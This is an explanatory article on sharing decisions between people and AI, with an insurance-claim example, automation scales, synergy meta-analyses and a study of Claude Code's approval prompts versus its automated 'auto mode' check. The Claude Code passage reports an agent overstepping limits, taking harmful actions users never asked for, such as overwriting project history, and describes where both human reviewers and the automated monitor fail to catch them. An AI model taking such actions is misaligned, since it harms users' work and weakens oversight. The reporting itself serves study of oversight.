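# Human Review or Full Automation: Who Should Make the Final Decision When AI Is Used in Professional Work

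## How can a decision be divided between a person and an AI?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to assess insurance claims, read medical scans, screen loan applications and check changes to software, all of which professionals used to do without AI. When an AI system can produce its own assessment, someone has to decide whether that assessment serves as advice to a professional or takes effect directly, so that a payment or a refusal letter goes out with no person involved. This problem is older than modern AI. Engineers working on remote-controlled machines, military lawyers and economists who study hierarchies have all had to describe how two parties share a decision, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

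Approval authority is the right to make a decision take effect. Four arrangements distribute it differently, and a single insurance claim can illustrate the differences.

### One claim under four arrangements

Suppose a homeowner claims $4,000 for water damage from a burst pipe. She uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The AI compares them with her policy and finds that the invoice is dated two days before she says the pipe burst. That could mean fraud, or somebody could have mistyped a date.

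Under guided review, the AI flags the mismatch, shows the two dates side by side and suggests an outcome, perhaps refusal. A claims adjuster then reviews the evidence and decides. The AI's suggestion takes effect only if the adjuster approves it. If nobody acts, the claim sits in a queue and the homeowner has neither her money nor an answer. A long queue also puts pressure on the adjuster to clear files quickly.

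An automated gatekeeper is an AI system whose own output approves, blocks or rejects a request before any person has looked at it. Here the mismatch triggers a rejection, and nobody at the insurer saw the file in time to stop the letter. An adjuster may reverse the rejection if the homeowner complains, but otherwise it stands, so the customer now has to catch a mistyped date instead of the insurer. Some gatekeepers can only approve or only reject, and this determines who bears their errors. If a system can pay claims but never refuse them, the insurer bears the cost of its wrong decisions.

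Selective automation uses a rule to determine which cases the AI decides alone. The insurer might let the AI pay any claim under $5,000 in which it finds no inconsistency, and send everything else to an adjuster. The homeowner's claim has inconsistent dates, so an adjuster decides it. Her neighbour's claim, for the same sum but with matching dates, is paid in seconds and nobody at the insurer sees it. If the staff do nothing, the neighbour still receives the money and the homeowner waits. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody reviews the errors the AI misses, so a forged invoice with the right dates would be paid.

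Under full automation, the AI decides every claim, including doubtful ones. People see cases only through appeals or audits, such as a monthly sample of one in a hundred. They can't stop a decision before it takes effect without switching the system off, and every payment or refusal stands unless someone acts. Full automation differs from a gatekeeper, which may control only one point in the process and leave adjusters to handle every claim that gets past it, although the two look the same to a homeowner whose claim is refused.

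### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people steer vehicles and manipulator arms at a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and no robot of the time could do the work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to give the computer part of the job. Their ten levels usually appear in a condensed form, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces. The table paraphrases the condensed version and applies it to the homeowner's claim.

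| Level | What the computer does | The homeowner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The adjuster reads the file unaided |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen offers: pay, pay part, refuse, ask for documents |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The screen offers: refuse, ask for documents |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen suggests refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The refusal goes out when the adjuster clicks "approve" |
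| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the adjuster stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The adjuster receives a notice of the refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The adjuster can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The adjuster receives notices of some refusals |
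| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No adjuster hears of the refusal |

Guided review sits at levels 4 and 5. Gatekeepers and full automation begin at level 7. Under selective automation, the level changes from one claim to the next. The step from level 5 to level 6 has the largest consequences. If the adjuster does nothing, a refusal is held back at level 5 but goes out at level 6, although the two screens might differ only by a countdown. A level 6 system works as guided review if the adjuster opens the file before the deadline, and as a gatekeeper otherwise.

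Johnson and colleagues object to the way designers have used this list. The 1978 table ran to three pages, had separate columns for the functions of person and computer, and, according to its title, covered only a single decisive step. Later researchers applied it to whole jobs. Sheridan himself said he was surprised by how seriously people took the levels. The numbers also don't reliably measure who has more control. At level 3 in the table, the computer has removed "pay" from the options it shows, and an adjuster who has no other way to learn the options has lost more control than a 3 out of 10 suggests.

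Johnson and colleagues propose asking instead, at each step, what each party depends on the other for. To approve an action, a person needs the reasoning behind it and some indication of confidence, and the computer needs the approval and any constraints on what it may do. By this test, a system that shows the adjuster the two conflicting dates differs from one that shows the word "refuse" above a button, even though both are at level 5.

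Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of the difficulty in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the homeowner's case, the AI fetches the policy and the invoice, compares the dates, proposes an outcome and, if the insurer permits, sends the letter. Guided review heavily automates the first two stages, but in the third the AI only suggests an outcome. The fourth can be automated without changing who decides, as when an adjuster approves a payment and software transfers the money. The stages still depend on one another, because even an adjuster who is free to choose any outcome relies on the documents the AI gathered.

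Which parts of a decision are automated can affect results as much as how much is automated. In a simulated control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options reduced people's workload and improved their understanding of the situation, but it raised performance only slightly.

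AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks, make the stages easier to merge, because the same system can analyse a claim and issue the payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They describe an agent's authority as four sets of permissions: which data it may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take. On this view, an AI's permissions matter more than the wording of its output. An agent that writes "refuse" is making a recommendation if it cannot send the letter, but is issuing a refusal if it has access to the mailing system. Other scales start from the worker instead of the machine. The Human Agency Scale, for example, grades tasks by how much human involvement they call for.

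### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents and company statements mostly use fewer terms, based on where the person stands in relation to a "loop", a process of deciding and acting. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of AI for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The standard threefold version appears in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

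Applied to insurance, these terms put the adjuster in the loop under guided review, on the loop under a level 6 system with a veto, and out of the loop under full automation. But the labels depend on what one counts as the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The same driver, doing the same thing, is in the loop if it covers the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Selective automation has the same ambiguity. No human is in the loop if it covers only the neighbour's claim, but if it covers the claims department, the managers who wrote the $5,000 rule and read the monthly audit are on the loop.

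Recent attempts to define the terms for human oversight have not removed their ambiguity. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system, from a human in the loop, who takes part in its decisions, and a human on the loop, who supervises and intervenes when needed. Its examples come from clinical trials. A researcher in command approves, modifies or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks, while a researcher in the loop reviews the AI's selection of participants. Both are guided review. In the "on the loop" example, an AI processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on those it cannot handle. This is selective automation, and the person need not monitor the routine reports. "On the loop" therefore covers both someone who supervises the AI's decisions and can intervene, and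 someone who handles only the cases the AI passes on.

DiNapoli's second, more serious objection is that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of the involvement. An adjuster who spends four seconds on each file satisfies it. Human Rights Watch had already allowed for this by defining a weapon as fully autonomous when a human is nominally "on the loop" but supervises it too little to matter. Legal rules on human involvement set their own tests. Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" to describe people who have supervised a machine for so long that they have lost track of what it is doing and recover poorly when it fails. This can happen to people whose official role is to be in the loop.

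### Formal and real authority

The adjuster's signature on a refusal shows who had the right to refuse, but not who determined the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a theory of this difference, separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's board has formal authority over its executives, but the executives may dominate the board in practice. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

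In the model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost in effort that climbs as *E* rises. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows the facts picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. One who does not know them accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blind could be worse, and that proposal is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B*. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

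*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

The second term, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is the probability that the subordinate has real authority. In this case, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal without examining it, despite having the power to overrule it.

Here the adjuster is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. Suppose the AI always has an informed proposal (*e* = 1) and *α* is 0.9. If the adjuster signs every file but properly investigates only one in five, the AI's proposal decides the other 80%. The expected value is 0.2*B* + 0.8 × 0.9*B*, or 0.92*B*. Investigating half the files would raise it to 0.95*B*, a gain of 0.03*B* for two and a half times the work. With a better AI, at an *α* of 0.99, the same extra work gains only 0.003*B*. So the more often the AI is right, the less reason the adjuster has to investigate, and signing unread files can be a sensible use of time even though some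 of the refusals signed will be wrong. If anything, this calculation overstates the value of the adjuster's investigations, since the model assumes that whoever investigates successfully learns the whole truth.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while their superior keeps formal authority. An overloaded superior has little time to learn about each matter and ends up endorsing proposals she would otherwise have rejected. Urgency has the same effect, and the order of work can too. Starting from a subordinate's finished report saves the superior time, but if she waits for the report, she may have no time left to do anything except accept it. Guided review normally follows this order, with the AI's assessment already on the screen when the adjuster opens the file.

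The theory's main argument for giving formal authority away is that subordinates work harder at finding things out when they know nobody can overrule them. This does not apply to an AI system, which reads an invoice just as closely whether or not it can be overruled. The argument may still apply to the adjuster, who is a subordinate of the insurer. An adjuster whose decisions the insurer's system can overturn has less reason to telephone the plumber and ask about the date. Real authority can also lie with people who never open a claim, such as the analyst who set the limit for automatic payment at $5,000.

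### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling

People who share decisions with a machine may show automation bias, the tendency to accept its suggestions without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. For example, an insurance adjuster might follow an AI's suggestion to refuse a homeowner's claim because of a wrong date, even though a plumber's note in the same file explains the error.

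Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person. For example, an adjuster might see the AI make one foolish mistake, ignore its flags from then on, and miss more frauds as a result.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a professional once had, caused by doing the task less or only with AI. The worry predates AI in offices. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating industrial plants could increase the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach was to automate normal running and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Selective automation puts adjusters in much the same position, because they get the strange claims but no longer see the ordinary ones that taught them what a normal claim looks like.

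## Does a person with an AI decide better than the AI alone?

Suppose an insurer tests its adjusters on 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right outcome. The adjusters get 80% right on their own and 88% when they see the AI's suggestions. The AI alone gets 92%. The AI helped the adjusters, but the insurer would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

Researchers use "human augmentation" for cases where a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy", which some call complementarity, for cases where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is a good reason to give adjusters the AI's output, but it doesn't show whether the adjusters should keep approval authority. To decide that, the insurer has to know how the AI performs without them, which many studies don't measure.

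### What the experiments find on average

The largest collection of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate experiments. It covers 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. These yielded 1,955 effect sizes, each one a measured difference between two conditions. Because one experiment might score accuracy and another speed, the analysis converts every difference to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

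*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and *SD* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores within each group. *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for how small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If adjusters' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of about 5 points.

People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), a gain that would lift an average adjuster above roughly 70% of unassisted colleagues. But the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). That is a loss of three and a half points on the adjusters' test.

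The second result is based on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged eight of those experiments as outliers. Without them, the loss shrinks to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favors the baseline, because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment may have been a little lucky.

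Still, two analyses with almost no studies in common have now found the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older, non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size 0.23). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly concern something close to guided review.

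In the 2024 analysis, the result also depended on which partner was stronger. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Two experiments with the same design, each using an AI that was 73% accurate, illustrate the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. That fits both results, although neither experiment tested it directly.

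AI now outperforms the person more often than it did in those experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) documents how quickly AI systems have passed expert scores on well-defined tasks. It also describes a 2024 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, barely above the 74% for physicians without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

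In the newer meta-analysis, AI improved people's performance by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger than the person, but not where the person was stronger. The AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, in which people choose among set options, as adjusters do. On creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally. Pairs did better on both comparisons when they divided the work, such as by handling different sub-tasks. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants.

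These associations need testing in further experiments, because features of the studies overlap and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular claims department. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high. AI agents searched for the studies, screened them and extracted the data. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions made on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The authors did the human checks themselves, on equally small samples.

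A more basic objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Typically, participants attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. When participants received the AI's explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, and when they received both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

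If Berger and colleagues are right, the averages understate what experienced reviewers can do in jobs where they soon learn the outcome. Claims adjusters often don't get this feedback. An adjuster who wrongly refuses an honest claim may never learn of the mistake unless the customer appeals.

### When does review raise accuracy?

An insurer can use three numbers to work out whether its reviewers help. The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are right. The catch rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The spoil rate, *s*, is the share of the AI's right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones.

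A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer did not spoil its output, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *s*) of all cases, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*f*. Adding these gives

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Without review, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from the joint accuracy leaves (1 − *a*)*f* − *a·s*, so review helps only if

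(1 − *a*)*f* > *a·s*.

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer overturns a correct one. The table gives three examples, all with an illustrative catch rate of 40%.

| AI accuracy | Spoil rate | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Right outputs spoilt per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
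| 95% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 95% | 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 96.05% |
| 80% | 3% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |

A reviewer with a 3% spoil rate raises the weaker AI's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and lowers the stronger one's by almost one point. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger AI makes fewer errors to catch and gives more right answers to spoil. Review breaks even when the spoil rate is *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*. With a 40% catch rate, this is 10% for an AI that is 80% accurate, 2.1% at 95% accuracy and 0.4% at 99%. The catch rate might also fall as the AI improves, if the errors that remain are the ones people find hardest to see.

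Equivalently, more than half of the overrides that change whether a decision is right must be improvements. In the first row of the table, only 20 of 48.5 (41%) are. If a reviewer's overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is right, the catch and spoil rates are equal, so the reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person working with a more accurate AI, where the final decision always follows any answer the two agree on. They prove that the pair is more accurate than either alone if, and only if, the AI is wrong in most of the cases where the final decision sides with the person against it. They compare this result with data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The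 pair outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and they overrode it wrongly more often than rightly.

A catch rate means little by itself. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 203 of the AI's 306 errors, a catch rate of 66%. But they also changed 249 of its 1,242 right answers to wrong ones, a spoil rate of 20%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Specialists judging videos of bowel lesions caught only 42% of the AI's errors, but they spoilt only 5.5% of its right answers, and accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

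The condition treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they seldom are. In the first row of the table, review would still be worthwhile if each error caught mattered at least 1.43 times as much as each correct output the reviewer spoils. That could easily be the case if the adjuster mostly catches large forged invoices and mostly spoils small payments. The reviewer's time, however, counts against review.

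An organisation also cannot find its catch and spoil rates without cases whose right answers it knows. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, stress that synergy can only be measured afterwards, and that nobody knows how well it survives an update to the AI. An insurer that measured its reviewers against last year's AI would have to measure them again against this year's. Ferrario et al. add that synergy is a relative standard. A poor adjuster and a poor AI can achieve it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone.

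### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful professional can turn right answers into wrong ones by misjudging how much the AI's opinion adds to her own. For example, an insurance adjuster suspects fraud because a plumber's invoice predates the burst pipe, and then the AI flags the claim as suspicious. She now feels that two independent judgments agree, although the AI flagged the claim because of the same date. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

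Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out its consequences in a model where someone estimates an unknown quantity, such as the true cost of a repair. The person and the AI each average several clues. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, measures how reliable an estimate is, and it rises with the number of clues. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what anyone would know before seeing any clues, *τ*ₕ the precision of the person's clues and *τ*ₐ that of the AI's. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

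The expected squared error is 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ) for the person alone and 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*ₐ) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI's estimate but treats it as independent of her own, it is

1/*T* + 2*λτ*ₐ/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ.

The first term is the error she would make if the two estimates were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which arises because the AI has less to add than she thinks and because she counts the shared clues twice. The table applies the model to an AI whose clues are one and a half times as precise as the person's (*τ*₀ = *τ*ₕ = 1 and *τ*ₐ = 1.5). Lower numbers are better.

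| Who makes the estimate | Error at 20% overlap | Error at 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.335 | 0.433 |
| Person with AI, allowing for it perfectly | 0.331 | 0.397 |

At 20% overlap, the AI has only three-tenths of the person's clues, so she adds a good deal that is new, and ignoring the overlap barely worsens her decisions. At 60%, the AI has nine-tenths of her clues. As in the meta-analyses, the person then does better with the AI than alone, but not as well as the AI alone. Even perfect use of both estimates would beat the AI alone by only 0.003, so a small mistake in combining them is enough to erase the benefit.

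In general, when overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps the person. Above one half, a weak AI makes her estimates worse than they would be without it, because double-counting hurts them more than the AI's new information helps. Above a higher threshold, 75% in this example, a person with an AI is never the best choice, and the work should go to whichever of the two is better alone. If the AI keeps improving while people keep ignoring the overlap, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice at any overlap above zero.

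This last result depends on the model's assumption that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap completely and never learns to account for it. Someone who accounted for it perfectly would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues propose training people to recognise shared evidence, and training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

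### How well do professionals overrule algorithms?

Radiologists make much the same mistake as the person in the model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

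The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image. Giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its value, but treating shared evidence as independent can make a decision worse than it would have been without the advice. The researchers then calculated the best arrangement for each case and found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few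 to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

The AI in this experiment was an academic system from 2019, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But the radiologists were probably not just careless. They performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who first read the same X-rays, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Studies of real decisions reach similar conclusions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that the test was introduced at different times across 131 locations and that it made new workers stay about 15% longer. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires than others who faced similar applicants. If managers had mostly overruled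 the test because of things it missed, their hires should have been better. Length of stay is an imperfect measure of a good hire, but it matters a great deal to firms that constantly replace staff.

Bail decisions are harder to study, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a method to estimate the accuracy of judges' decisions despite this gap, and applies it to a US city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. Most judges made overrides that were no better than random. By the arithmetic above, random overrides of an algorithm that is usually right will make decisions worse.

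The hiring test and the bail algorithm both predate today's AI systems. Their findings are probably more worrying for reviewers now, because a more accurate system leaves them fewer errors to find.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Their results are the best argument for keeping a person in charge, because a rule against overrides would have prevented their improvements as well as their colleagues' mistakes. An organisation could track the outcomes of each reviewer's overrides and let only those who override well keep that power, provided it has enough cases to distinguish skill from luck.

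Reviewers can add most when they have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, seeing the clinical history moved the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard, while seeing the AI's predictions did not improve them significantly. For example, an opaque patch on an X-ray is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a greater concern. The AI had only the image, so it could not take the cough into account. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, whereas the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them.

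Independent evidence is especially valuable for detecting something rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and raises the alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases. If both have examined the patient and both raise the alarm, the chance is 83%. Only the two alarms together would justify treatment. The same calculation would apply to an insurer looking for a rare type of fraud, as long as the adjuster and the AI relied on different evidence.

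Medical diagnosis offers large-scale evidence that people and AI systems make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses across more than 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, as their errors partly cancelled out. This differs from guided review. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. A reviewer's judgement can therefore be useful even when having the reviewer correct the AI's output is not.

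An organisation has some control over how much its reviewers know that the AI does not. The AI in the radiology experiment lacked the clinical histories largely because privacy rules make such records laborious to prepare for training, but a system that can read text could use them. An insurance adjuster learns almost nothing that the AI lacks by rereading the photographs and the invoice. If she phones the plumber and learns that he wrote the wrong date, she has new information, but the AI can use it too once she adds it to the file.

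## How often do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Few organisations know what share of the AI's errors their reviewers catch, because a missed error looks like any other approved decision until somebody complains. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Two experiments published in 2026 did this, one with software testers and the other with doctors and medical students.

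### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user to review and approve these actions first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. This decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

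Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks commands in the user's place, on the same commands.

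The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. By Anthropic's count, the check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither did.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
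| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands. That is 800 more than the testers stopped alone (143), but only 6 more than the check stopped alone (937), an increase from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added so little partly because they caught few commands overall, and partly because they were unusually bad at catching the 116 that the check missed. If they had blocked those at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of them instead of 6.

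A reviewer with a catch rate this low can introduce very few errors of her own before she lowers accuracy. Suppose an insurance adjuster catches 13.6% of the mistakes made by an AI that is 95% accurate. By the break-even formula, she lowers accuracy if she wrongly changes more than 0.7% of the AI's correct outputs. That limit is about a third of what it would be if she caught 40% of the mistakes.

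People also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers with long sessions and those with short ones. Still, the company says its users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so 5% may be the more realistic figure for a busy user.

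The comparison warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the automated check, and wanted to show that the check could safely replace the prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and little idea of which commands were normal there. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder than usual.

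Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because an AI model graded the harm, flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

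The experiment's larger gap is that it didn't measure how often either side blocks safe commands. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Other data give a rough idea of these rates. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, so if nearly all commands are safe, people probably block at most 3% of the safe ones. When Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. These figures come from different people, work and versions of the check, so they can't show which side blocks fewer safe commands. But they don't suggest that the check gets its high catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

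### What the automated check misses

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, replacing guided review with an automated check. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check, as do edits inside the project folder, which users can review and undo later. An AI model assesses anything else in up to two steps.

The first step is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. In the engineers' tests, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of safe actions. The second step reasons through whatever the filter flagged, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. The engineers had collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of a set like this, but the two steps together missed 17%, or about nine of the 52.

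A mistaken block usually causes little disruption, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts the user whether or not anything is wrong.

In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, Claude might respond by overwriting the project's history, and the check might treat the request as consent. Unlike the check, the user knows what she meant, so she could stop the command if she read it. Anthropic accepts that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems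 themselves. The experiment with planted commands is weak evidence about such cases, because those commands were clearly dangerous and probably didn't depend on what anyone had meant.

### When the AI breaks down

The planted command was a single bad proposal from a system that otherwise worked, but reviewers may also have to notice that the system itself has stopped working, for example after a faulty update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each sound.

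The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording than the one in the headphones, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

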